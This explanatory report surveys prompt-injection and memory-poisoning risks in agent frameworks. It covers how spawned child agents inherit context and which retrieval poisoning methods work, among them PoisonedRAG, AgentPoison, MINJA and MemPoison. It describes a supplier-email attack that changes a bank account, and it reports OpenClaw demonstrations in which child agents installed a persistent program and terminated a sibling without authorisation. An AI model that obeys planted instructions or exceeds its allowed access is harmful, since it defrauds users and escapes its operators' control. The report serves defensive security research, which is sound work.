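# Security risks of AI agents that create other agents and query vector databases at runtime

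## How agents create other agents and retrieve context

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. On each pass, the model receives text and produces either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to search the web, run a command on a computer or change a database record. Software around the model, which developers call a framework or harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text for the next pass. The agent's context is all the text the model receives on one pass.

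Many frameworks now offer a tool that lets one agent (the parent) start, or spawn, another (the child). Frameworks also connect agents to vector databases, which return the stored texts closest in meaning to a query. Agents that spawn one another, exchange messages or share a vector database form an agent network.

Developers use child agents to work in parallel and to keep long searches out of the parent agent's context, and they use vector databases to supply facts that the model never learned in training. As a result, much of the text that steers an agent comes from documents and other agents at runtime, and an attacker may have written some of it.

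### One step of an agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The framework first builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which files the agent may touch, and the user's request. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant, where "assistant" marks the model's own earlier output. The model then produces either a tool call or a final message for the user, which ends the loop. After a tool call, the framework runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again.

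Each new prompt in this design begins with the entire previous prompt. A web page that the agent opened on its third tool call is therefore still in the context on its fortieth, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary of the conversation, which became the new input. If the summary repeated an instruction from the web page, that instruction could remain in the context after the page was removed.

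Some of an agent's context predates the current conversation. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026), a security analysis of agent networks, distinguishes three kinds of agent memory: the conversation window, external stores such as vector databases, and files of notes and settings that persist between sessions. The framework draws on these sources when it assembles a context, so two runs of identical code can behave differently if someone edited a note or added a database entry in between.

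### One spawn call

Agent frameworks handle the creation of another agent as an ordinary tool call. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, documentation for developers who build agents on Claude models, describes the process. The parent's model first writes a task as a string of text. That string is the only content that passes from parent to child, unless the child starts as a copy of the parent's conversation, which some products allow. The parent therefore has to include every file path, error message and decision that the child will need.

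Next the framework assembles the child's context from a system prompt that defines the child's role, the task string, any standing instructions for the project, and descriptions of the tools the child may use. *AOrchestra* (2026) presents a research system that creates agents on demand from four parts: an instruction, a working context, a set of tools and a model. Tools often need credentials, which are the passwords or access keys that let a program act on someone's behalf. Frameworks differ on where a child's credentials come from. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, merges in the main agent's credentials as a fallback.

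The child then runs its own loop, in which it may open dozens of files or make dozens of searches. In Anthropic's design, all of that material stays in the child's context. The framework returns only the child's final message to the parent, as the result of the tool call, and the parent then continues. *AOrchestra* returns somewhat more: a short summary of the result, references to any files the child produced, and error messages if the task failed.

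No developer needs to draw up the resulting family of agents in advance. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude decides on its own when to spawn a child and how many to spawn, and a child can spawn children in turn, so that one request can grow into a tree. Cai and colleagues put this formally. Let A be the set of agents in a network and E the set of links from parents to children. An agent a that has the capability to spawn may create an agent b that is not yet in A, and the network changes as follows:

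A ← A ∪ {b},  E ← E ∪ {(a, b)}

A reviewer who examined every agent in A before release has not examined b, which its parent creates at runtime. At most, the reviewer has examined the framework's rules for creating agents, and those rules let the parent's model write the new agent's task.

Child agents also differ in how long they last. Cai and colleagues call a child task-oriented if it starts from a predefined prompt, does one piece of work, returns its output and keeps nothing. A session-based child keeps its conversation open over many turns and accumulates history. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* similarly distinguishes a subagent run, which ends, from a session, which does not. An instruction planted in a session-based child can keep influencing it turn after turn. A task-oriented child is a smaller target, but if an attacker has corrupted its predefined prompt, every new child that starts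 from that prompt is corrupted too.

The distinction between single-task and session-based agents is not always clear. Anthropic lets a parent agent resume a finished child, which then recovers its full history of tool calls, results and reasoning. A session-based agent can also create a series of single-task children and collect their outputs, so text that many short-lived agents gathered may end up in one long-lived context.

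### One retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching text from a store and adding it to a model's prompt. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the technique in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). The team aimed to reduce a model's factual errors by giving it current or specialised documents.

Before retrieval, a program splits each document into chunks, because the relevant point may be hard to find in a long text. Very short chunks, however, may not make sense on their own. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the database stores the embedding alongside the text. *LM-DSB* (2026) describes a working system that writes daily safety bulletins for construction sites. The system splits 37 health and safety documents into chunks of 1,024 tokens (a token is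 a word or part of a word), and neighbouring chunks overlap by 200 tokens.

When an agent sends a query, the same embedding model converts the query into numbers too. The database compares the query's embedding q with the embedding d of each stored chunk, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions affect the score. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, although real ones have hundreds or more. A query about a supplier's bank details has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and three stored emails have (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so the scores are just the sums of products, which are 0.96, 0.80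 and 0. The database ranks the emails in that order and returns the top k, a number that the developer sets. With k = 2, only the first two emails enter the agent's context.

*LM-DSB* retrieves up to three chunks (k = 3) and applies a similarity threshold of 0.65. Some systems add a second model that reorders the candidates before selection. In either case, the framework places the original text of the selected chunks in the prompt, next to the question.

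The formula has no term for who wrote a chunk or whether it is true. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which examines retrieval on small offline devices, points out that an answer's quality and safety both depend on which chunks the index returns, and that vector distances alone determine which ones it returns. *LM-DSB* keeps the file name and page number of every chunk, but for citations. An attacker who can add a text to the store therefore has to make it resemble the questions that agents ask, which is the aim of poisoning methods, and then get the model to act on it.

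One agent may retrieve a passage for another to use. In *LM-DSB*, a researcher agent routinely runs the query and passes the retrieved chunks to a writer agent, which composes the bulletin.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A model can act on instructions in a document it was only supposed to read because it receives the document and the developer's prompt as one string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the basic operation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data, and ‖ means that the program joins the two end to end. Nothing in that operation prevents whoever wrote d from including instructions.

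Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, named after the standard language for database queries, an attacker types part of a command into a field meant for a name or a date, and the database executes it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recalls that programmers solved this with parameterised queries rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. A parameterised query fixes the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, so the database cannot parse the input as a command. This works because SQL has a formal grammar that distinguishes code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers can mark off untrusted text with delimiters, role labels and warnings, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey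 of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers useful engineering practices but not a hard boundary.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role labels count inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for different roles and trained a classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Since the words were the same in every case, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in an open model, gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with no tags and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user input, so the style of the text outweighed its label.

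Their attack experiments support the same conclusion. An agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload the file. A plain fake command succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on all models but one, where it succeeded in 26%. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the style of the target model, success rose to between 56 and 70%. Rephrasing such forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the style helped cause the attacks to succeed.

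These results support only a claim about reliability. Most of the models ignored nearly all of the plain commands, so Mostafavi (2026) overstates the case in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* by writing that any untrusted text an agent retrieves, whether from an email, a database record or another agent, represents executable code. Ye and colleagues argue that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text comes from, so an unfamiliar attack gets through. The six models in their main tests were OpenAI releases from 2025. Newer models may well resist these particular forgeries, but they still receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.

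Prompt injection is the general name for an attack that plants instructions in a model's input. It is direct when the attacker types the instruction into the channel meant for the user. It is indirect when the attacker hides the instruction in material that an agent reads in the course of a legitimate task, in which case the user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text. The planted text is the payload. Cai and colleagues model its arrival as the addition of one element, ε, to the memory m(a) of an agent a:

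m(a) ← m(a) ∪ {ε}

A contextual exploit is any attack that works through the content of an agent's context and needs no flaw in the program code. The attacker only needs to be able to put text into a channel that the agent reads. Indirect prompt injection is one example, and a false entry in a shared store or a misleading report from a child agent can work the same way.

### The supplier email

For example, a company might use agents to manage its supplier accounts. An employee asks the parent agent to settle the week's invoices and update the supplier records. The parent spawns a reader child, which can search a vector database of supplier emails and save notes there but cannot alter accounts. It also spawns a payments child, which can change account records, including the bank account where each supplier is paid, but cannot search the emails. The company's mail system automatically adds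 incoming messages to the database, so an outsider can add text to it by emailing the company. One email, apparently from a regular supplier, contains instructions for any agent that reads it to replace the supplier's bank account with another one.

The payload can reach the reader in a retrieved passage. The reader searches for messages about payment, the email ranks among the top k results, and its text enters the reader's context. If the reader's model follows the instruction, the reader's tools limit the harm. The reader can run further searches or slant its report, but it has no tool that can act on an account.

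On the summary route, the payload travels further. The reader reports to the parent that the supplier has new bank details, and the parent includes the change in a task for the payments child. The payments child receives only that task, not the email. This protects it from the attacker's exact words but also leaves it no sign that the request began with a stranger. OpenClaw's documentation classes a child's output as a report that cannot override the user's instructions, and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, scans a child's final message for imitated control tags and similar patterns. However, the scan never removes or rewords the child's text, and a false statement about a bank account in ordinary business prose contains no such pattern. The attack can work even if the reader obeys nothing in the email and summarizes it accurately, as long as the parent takes the summary's content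 as fact.

In the write-back route, one agent saves text to the database and a later agent retrieves it. Suppose the reader agent saves a note that the supplier has changed banks. The database embeds the note like any other text, and a child agent that the parent spawns a month later retrieves it. Agents also use such notes for legitimate purposes. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents turn physics theory into machine-checkable proofs, a scouting agent leaves a memo on useful results, and the parent agent can include it in the starting context of a later proof-writing agent so that the later agent doesn't have to repeat the search. In the supplier case, the company's own agent wrote the note, and the note stays in the database after someone deletes the original email.

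## What a child agent inherits from its parent

In the supplier example, the payments child receives only a task string, so the stranger's email never enters its context. Some frameworks instead copy the parent's whole conversation into the child, so the child receives everything the parent has read, including any passages earlier children quoted in their reports. Cai and colleagues built a formal model of this kind of inheritance, demonstrated its consequences on OpenClaw and compared OpenClaw with two other open-source frameworks.

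### A tree of agents and its rules

In the model, a network begins with one main agent, a₀, and every other agent has exactly one parent. If a chain of spawns leads from a₀ to every other agent, the network is a tree rooted at a₀. An agent's descendants are all the agents below it in the tree, at any depth.

Each agent has a role, such as retrieval or verification, and the role determines which tools and outside services the agent may use. It also has a memory, m(a), and a set of capabilities, such as spawning or terminating agents. At every spawn, the child b receives one of three memory modes:

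- inherit-full: b receives all of its parent's memory, m(a);
- inherit-partial: b receives a part of it, σ(a, b), that the parent selects;
- agent-agnostic: b receives none of it.

Cai and colleagues then state three invariants, conditions that a secure framework must maintain whatever its models do. The memory invariant requires that a child hold no more of its parent's memory than its mode allows. The resource invariant, Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), limits a child b to τ(ρ(b)), the set of resources that its role ρ(b) authorises. In the supplier example, this would keep the reader child from accessing account records. The termination invariant allows an agent to terminate only its direct children, except that a₀ may terminate any agent.

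The memory invariant limits only how much text a child receives, regardless of what the text contains. A framework can therefore copy a payload into a child in inherit-full mode without violating the invariant. The model also represents a payload as a fixed item, ε, that is either in an agent's memory or absent from it. This fits verbatim copying but not the summary route in the supplier example, where the attack works even though ε never reaches the payments child.

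### Two consequences of copying

Suppose that the main agent's memory contains a payload and that every spawn copies the parent's memory in full, so that m(b) = m(a). Each child of a₀ then holds ε. Each grandchild copies a memory that holds ε, and the same step repeats for every later generation. Writing a₀ ≺ b for "b is a descendant of a₀", the result is:

if ε ∈ m(a₀), then ε ∈ m(b) for every b with a₀ ≺ b

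One injection into the root therefore reaches the whole tree, provided the root reads it before spawning any children. The formula leaves out this condition. A child's copy of the context contains only what the parent had read when it spawned the child, so a child that started before the payload arrived is clean, and so are its descendants. Cai and colleagues describe the result as a worst case. It holds for session-based children that receive the full conversation, whereas a task-oriented child receives the payload only if the contaminated part of the context goes into its starting prompt.

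The other result concerns cleaning up. A parent spawns a child at time t₀, when the parent's memory contains ε. At a later time t₁ someone notices the payload and deletes it from the parent. The child has been working from its own copy since t₀, and nothing updates that copy:

ε ∉ m(a) at t₁, but ε ∈ m(b)

Passing less to the child does not solve this problem, because a child that received even one contaminated passage keeps it. The child also misses legitimate changes. If the user withdraws an instruction or adds a restriction after the child is created, the child keeps following the earlier instructions. A contaminated child that can create its own children will pass the payload to them even after the parent has been cleaned, and an audit of the parent alone would miss them all.

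Full copying can greatly increase the number of agents a payload reaches. Suppose a contaminated main agent spawns three children, and each child spawns three more. Full copying contaminates all 3 + 9 = 12 descendants. If each spawn from a contaminated parent instead passes on the payload with probability 0.2, perhaps because parents write task strings and only sometimes include the attacker's text, the expected number of contaminated children is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A grandchild receives the payload only if both spawns leading to it pass it on, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected number of contaminated grandchildren is 9 × 0.04 = 0.36. The expected total is 0.96 contaminated agents out of 12.

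Individual runs vary widely around that average. If the three spawns from the main agent are independent, the probability that the payload reaches no descendant is 0.8³, or about 51%. In the remaining runs, it reaches about two agents on average.

If each agent creates three children and a contaminated parent passes the payload to each child with probability 0.2, the expected number of contaminated agents is multiplied by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 each generation, so contamination fades with depth. It grows if the probability exceeds one third. OpenClaw allows five generations of children by default, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. At three children per agent, a contaminated agent would have 363 descendants over five generations. Full copying would contaminate all of them, while a probability of 0.5 would contaminate about 20 on average and a probability of 0.2 about 1.4. These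 probabilities are illustrative, because Cai and colleagues did not measure how often a parent passes a payload to a child. An attacker could also raise the probability by writing a payload that tells each agent to repeat it.

### Four demonstrations on OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues installed OpenClaw 3.13 in an isolated container and kept most default settings, but turned on command-line access. They talked to the agents through a server on the chat platform Discord.

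To test memory inheritance, they told the main agent to read a file and report its contents whenever a message contained a keyword. They then had it spawn a child whose only job was to tell jokes about history, changed the file, and sent the child the keyword. The child opened the file and reported the new contents. A copied conversation could not have included those contents, so the child must have followed the rule itself. It is less certain how the child got the rule. OpenClaw also loads standing files of instructions and tool notes into children, and the main agent's model decides what to save to files, so the rule could have been in a saved note.

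A second demonstration concerned state that falls out of date. The main agent had to check that a shared file was marked safe and then record that it had verified the file. Meanwhile, a child overwrote the file, marking it as compromised. The final record still certified the file as safe, and neither agent was notified of the other's action. Programmers know this as a race between a check and a later change. It is related to the result about stale memory but is not an instance of it, because nobody planted a payload in the parent, removed it and then watched whether the child still obeyed it. It follows from the model that the child would, but this was not demonstrated.

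To test the resource invariant, the researchers placed a disguised program on the machine and spawned a child for an unrelated purpose. They told the child to run the program and set it to start at every login. The child did both, and the program started again after a reboot. OpenClaw never blocked the child or asked for confirmation. The version they tested gave children every tool except four that manage sessions.

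One of those four was the spawning tool, so under the default settings of version 3.13 a child could not create children, and the keyword demonstration covers only one step from parent to child. OpenClaw has since changed this default, and children now receive the spawning tool until they reach the depth limit. This makes it easier to build deep trees of agents, where full copying does the most damage.

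In the last demonstration, the main agent ran two children that tracked the price of Bitcoin, one session-based and one task-oriented. The researchers asked the session-based child to terminate its sibling, and it complied, although it was not the sibling's parent and nobody had authorised it to do so. An attacker could use the same gap to shut down a child that monitors or verifies the work of others.

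Cai and colleagues reported the problems to the maintainers before publication. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, an agent now needs current authority as its controller to cancel another agent's run, and permission to read the run's history is not enough. This comes close to the termination invariant, but the rule applies to OpenClaw's own cancellation tool, and a child with command-line access might still find another way to stop a program.

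All four demonstrations show that a barrier was missing. In each, the researchers instructed the agents directly, because they assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent and studied what could happen next. The paper does not report the number of attempts or the attack success rate. The demonstrations are good evidence that OpenClaw 3.13 allowed these actions, but they do not show how often an email or a web page would trigger them.

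### Other models and narrower frameworks

Cai and colleagues repeated the demonstrations with five more models: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. All five reproduced the core behaviours. The researchers conclude that the flaws are in the framework and that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security.

The conclusion is sound for copying, because the framework copies a conversation before the child's model has processed anything. It is weaker for the excess tools and the terminated sibling, where the model had to follow the instructions it was given. A model that refused more often would make the framework's flaw harder to exploit but would not remove it. Without success rates, nobody can tell how much the five models' refusal rates differed.

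Unlike OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero do not offer session-based children. Each child starts from a predefined prompt for its role and receives only what the parent chooses to include, so a payload in the parent does not automatically reach every descendant. The sibling attack does not apply to either framework, because it needs a session-based child to receive the instruction.

A correction to the parent still does not reach a child that is already running, and neither framework checks whether an agent's role allows a tool when the agent calls it. Excess access was harder to exploit in practice, partly because both frameworks give children a narrower interface and partly because Hermes asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords, though the user must then recognise the attack.

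Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to missing features rather than deliberate protection. Both frameworks keep inheritance narrow only by convention, and no enforced policy would stop a later release from widening it. The comparison suggests that narrower inheritance reduces exposure, but the paper does not measure by how much.

### Links that the tree leaves out

Assuming that each agent has a single parent makes the network a tree and the results easy to prove. Cai and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a session is naturally confined to one conversation window, such as a WhatsApp chat. However, an agent can also receive text from agents that are not its ancestors, as in the supplier example's write-back route. The reader that saved the note is not an ancestor of the child that later retrieves it, so neither result about inheritance applies to the note.

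Some products include such links deliberately. In Claude Code, a developer can give a type of child a memory directory that persists across conversations. According to Anthropic, Claude Code places the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the directory's main file, whichever comes first, in the child's system prompt. The child can also edit the file, so if it saves a false statement there, the next child of the same type receives it, even if the two belong to different conversations and the second child's parent has never seen the statement. A reviewer who checked only what parents pass to their children would miss the false statement.

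The model also leaves out how agents exchange messages and what happens when several act at once, and it covers only frameworks that assign permissions by role. The count of 12 contaminated descendants is therefore an upper limit for spawning alone. The same payload could reach agents outside the tree through a shared store.

### Three proposed fixes

Cai and colleagues propose a capability registry to limit what children can do. When a parent spawns a child, the parent registers the capabilities and tools that the child's role allows, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. Before every tool call, the framework checks the entry and refuses any call the entry does not allow. A parent cannot grant a capability it lacks, and an agent's permission to terminate covers only its own children. If the framework intercepts every call, no prompt can widen a child's access.

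The registry leaves two gaps. A compromised parent still chooses the child's role, so it can pick the most powerful one that its own permissions cover. The registry also doesn't prevent a child from using a permitted tool for harm. In the supplier example, changing bank details is the payments child's job, so the registry would allow the fraudulent change.

The second fix divides the parent's memory into segments and gives each one a sensitivity label, such as public, task-local or privileged. A child receives only the segments that its role is cleared to see. In the keyword demonstration, the rule would have carried a task-local label, so the joke-telling child would not have received it. The whole mechanism depends on accurate labels, but Cai and colleagues leave open how a framework would assign them when text enters memory.

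Even accurate sensitivity labels might not keep a payload from reaching child agents. These labels record how secret a text is, but a payload's danger depends on who wrote it and what instructions it contains. A framework that filters by sensitivity alone could mark a stranger's email as public, because it contains no company secrets, and pass it to every child. Stopping the email would require another label for how much the source can be trusted.

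To deal with stale memory, the paper proposes a shared log that the framework can add to but nobody can delete from. Each entry records that someone has updated or revoked a segment of context. Before a child acts on a segment, it checks whether the log shows that the segment was revoked after the child was spawned. If so, the child must disregard the segment, and the parent does not have to resend the whole conversation. If the check is left to the child's model, the model might skip it. Cai and colleagues prefer a stricter version in which the framework rejects any write based on outdated material.

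A log of this kind helps only after someone has found the payload. It also tracks segments, so if a child has already restated the attacker's claim in a report or note, the new text is a separate segment, and revoking the original does not remove it.

The paper explains how each fix would have stopped the corresponding demonstration, but it reports no tests of the fixes. It also doesn't measure how much they would slow the system, how many legitimate tasks they would block, or how accurate automatic labels would be.

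### What three products pass on by default

According to their latest documentation, OpenClaw and Claude Code both start an ordinary child with a clean conversation. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a June 2026 guide to Codex, covers settings and permissions but does not specify how much of the parent's conversation a child receives.

| Product | Context | Tools | Permissions and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
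| OpenClaw | Clean conversation; a session attached to a chat thread copies the parent's | The parent's or target agent's tool policy, minus a fixed list | Shared credentials always available as a fallback |
| Claude Code | Clean conversation plus the task string; a fork copies the parent's | The main conversation's tools, minus two sets; a fork keeps them all | The main conversation's permission mode |
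| Codex | Not specified in the guide | The parent's tool connections, unless the child's own file sets others | The parent's sandbox and current approval choices |

The exceptions in the context column correspond to inherit-full. OpenClaw copies the conversation into a thread-attached session because, according to its documentation, such a session continues the current conversation in a follow-up thread. The copy includes the results of completed tool calls, so the child would receive a retrieved email word for word. If the conversation exceeds a size limit, the child starts without it. Copying by default may explain part of the keyword result, since the joke-telling child was session-based. However, the current documentation describes later releases than the one Cai and colleagues tested.

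The parent's model can also choose to copy its context to a child. In OpenClaw, it can request such a fork when it calls the spawning tool. Anthropic writes that Claude can start forks by default, unless the developer adds a rule against them. An agent that has read a payload may therefore decide whether its next child receives the payload verbatim. An ordinary OpenClaw child starts without the parent's context but still loads the workspace's standing files, so an attacker who can edit one of those files can reach the child without a fork.

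Default tool access has become tighter, but children still receive many tools. In 2025, a Claude Code child inherited every tool from the main conversation unless its author listed specific ones. Claude Code now removes a few tools from every child except forks, and more from children that run in the background. A background child still keeps the command line, file editing, web access and all tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside services. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* describes a fixed list of removed tools that covers scheduling and messages to other sessions. A later version of the documentation exempts persistent sessions that the user can open and type into. Neither product works out the smallest set of tools a task needs, which the resource invariant would require, although developers can set their own restrictions.

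A parent's permissions can override a child's stricter settings. Anthropic notes that if a Claude Code user has turned off approval prompts for the main conversation, every child runs without them too, even if the child's definition specifies them. Codex likewise reapplies the approval and sandbox choices of the parent's current turn when it spawns a child. In Claude Code, permissions can also pass from a child to its parent. When a user approves a background child's request for the rest of the session, the approval covers that kind of action by every agent in the session, including the main conversation, even if the user meant to trust only that child.

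Inheritance can also protect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs with network access off and, on a user's own machine, inside a sandbox that typically confines it to the current workspace. A child that inherits that sandbox cannot send stolen data to an attacker's server, even if it follows a payload exactly. Codex also allows only one generation of children unless the user raises the limit, and the June guide adds that it spawns them only at the user's explicit request. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on an independent blog, describes a newer mode in which Codex may also spawn children when it judges delegation useful.

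Credentials remain the least separated part of what a child inherits in OpenClaw, which by its own account cannot yet fully isolate authentication for each agent. A child keeps a snapshot of the tool rules that applied to the person who made the request, and later changes to those rules do not affect it while it works on its original task. Current global and sandbox restrictions still apply, however, and if an operator withdraws a special grant of tools, the framework blocks any further action that depended on it. This blocking resembles the revocation log that Cai and colleagues propose, but it covers only permissions. None of the three products documents a way to withdraw a passage of text from a child that has already received it.

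## Laboratory attacks on the vector database

A child agent can inherit a payload only if an agent above it has read one. An attacker can reach that agent by planting a payload in the vector database. The same entry can also reach children that inherit nothing, because any agent with a matching query can retrieve it. Researchers have tested such attacks since 2024, assuming attackers with less and less access. In early studies the attacker wrote entries directly into the database, while in later ones the attacker only talked to the agent or emailed its user.

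### Two conditions for a planted entry

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions for a successful attack on retrieval-augmented generation. The retrieval condition is that the planted text ranks among the top k results for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer once the text is in its context.

Retrieval ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's embedding. Suppose a question has the embedding (1, 0) and the best genuine passage has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.80. A planted text at (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.96 and ranks first. If the database returns only the top result (k = 1), the model never receives the genuine passage. With a larger k, it receives both and may still base its answer on the genuine one.

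An attack rarely succeeds unless the database returns the planted text and that text leads the model to give the attacker's answer. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies of the questions in a store of Wikipedia passages, the database returned the copies every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions. They also planted strings optimised only to make the model produce the wrong answer, but the database never returned them and the success rate was 2%. Their own method combines text that resembles the question with text that presents the wrong answer as fact, and it succeeded on 97% of the questions. The planted text contains a false claim but no command, so a filter that searches for instructions would not detect it.

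### Attackers who can write to the store

PoisonedRAG assumes an attacker who can add texts, for instance by editing Wikipedia, but cannot read the store or query the model. The researchers tested the attack on stores of 2,681,468, 5,233,329 and 8,841,823 passages. For each of 100 factual questions per store, they chose a wrong answer and planted five texts. They counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained the wrong answer as a string of characters. When they checked the replies for one store by hand, they found similar success rates.

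Across eight models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the attack success rate ranged from 88 to 99% when the attacker did not know which embedding model the store used. Without an attack, the default system answered 70 to 83% of the questions correctly.

Five texts are a tiny share of a store of millions, but the attack uses five for each question, so corrupting 100 answers takes 500. The system retrieved exactly five passages per question. On the smallest store, about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model usually received five texts that agreed on the wrong answer and none that contradicted them. The experiment therefore tests retrieval well but shows little about how a model chooses between conflicting sources. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later limited the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than existing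 attacks, which suggests that an attacker does not need to plant every retrieved passage.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) targeted agents' actions instead of their answers. They planted false examples in the memories of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that worked with patient records. Each example pairs a request with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop or the deletion of a patient's data. The request contains a trigger, a short string that the attacker optimises so that every request containing it maps to an otherwise empty region of the embedding space.

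The earlier example shows why such an entry can stay hidden. If the planted entry is at (0.28, 0.96), it scores 0.28 for an ordinary request at (1, 0), far below the genuine passage's 0.80. When the trigger moves the request to (0, 1), the planted entry scores 0.96 and the genuine passage scores 0.60.

The attack planted fewer than one entry per thousand in the database. It achieved 82% retrieval success and 63% end-to-end success, and it reduced the agents' performance on ordinary requests by less than 1%. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but the 63% figure is a better measure of harm because it counts only attacks that ended in the action the attacker intended.

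The attacker in this design needs a lot of access: a way to write to the store, an embedding model to optimise against, and a way to get the trigger into someone's request. However, Chen and colleagues found that triggers optimised on one embedding model often worked on others, including a closed model from OpenAI. The trigger is harder to do without. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) repeated the attack on a store of 1,000 entries. A planted entry appeared in the top five results for every query that contained the trigger, but for only 25% of queries without it.

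### Attackers who only talk to the agent or send it mail

An agent with long-term memory writes its own entries. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning, describes the cycle with two operations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ),  cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the record of that session, and U is the process that saves the record to memory. Before the session, the retrieval operation ρ uses the user's request xₜ to select a context cₜ from the memory left by the previous session. An attacker who controls a single tool result in τₜ may therefore influence Mₜ and every later session. The attacker does not need write access, but the payload must survive U, which may summarise, split or discard it.

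*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared among several people. The attacker's queries lead the agent to record a false chain of reasoning. Each successive query contains less of the prompting that produced this reasoning, so the saved record looks like any other. Gowda quotes a success rate of 98.2% from the original work. That figure measures how often the records reached the memory. It does not measure how often another user's question retrieved one or how the agent then behaved.

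*MemoryGraft*, which Srivastava and He published in December 2025, needs no trigger. It targets agents that save past experiences and reuse them in similar tasks, so a false experience can affect a user who has typed nothing unusual. Two later papers criticise the evidence for it. One objects that the attack assumes a memory that stores every input, and the other that Srivastava and He tested it on their own agent rather than on leading memory systems. Both papers propose rival attacks, but their objections are specific and affect any estimate of how well the attack would work on other systems.

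*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on memories that select what they keep. In such a system, a model extracts facts from a conversation and rewrites them before storage. Older triggers tend to fail because the model drops them as noise, paraphrases them, or saves them in a different entry from the attacker's false claim. MemPoison combines the trigger and the claim in one coherent statement and makes the trigger resemble a name, because models usually leave names unchanged when they rewrite a text.

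The researchers gave a personal, a medical and a financial agent 2,000 harmless entries each, then planted one malicious entry in each through a single turn of conversation. They asked each agent 100 test questions. An attack succeeded if the agent followed the payload in its final response to a question containing the trigger. They also ran AgentPoison and MINJA under the same conditions, on a plain vector store and on three selective memory systems. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three agents.

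| Memory | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector store | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

Selective memory nearly eliminated the older attacks on two of the three systems. Part of that drop is due to the test, because Chen and colleagues designed AgentPoison for direct write access and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to conversation. However, Gowda independently found the same pattern on Mem0, where AgentPoison's retrieval success fell from 100% to zero. Rewriting apparently removes odd strings but lets through plausible sentences such as the ones MemPoison supplies.

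The choice of model mattered most when the model controlled what went into memory. When Mem0 handled storage, the attack succeeded against all seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, at rates from 82 to 95%, including 88% for Claude Opus 4.6. In Hermes, one of the frameworks Cai and colleagues compared, the agent's own model decides what to save. When Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes, three models followed the payload every time and GPT-5.4 did so in 71% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 12%, mostly because it saved the payload in only 20% of attempts.

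MemPoison still relies on a trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide it in a web page or document that the user asks the agent to summarise, or choose trigger words that the target is likely to use.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack that uses neither a trigger nor a conversation with the agent. The attacker can only send the user an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, the message says that a colleague has a new email address. The agent saves the change, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the email goes to the attacker. This closely resembles the supplier email and its write-back route.

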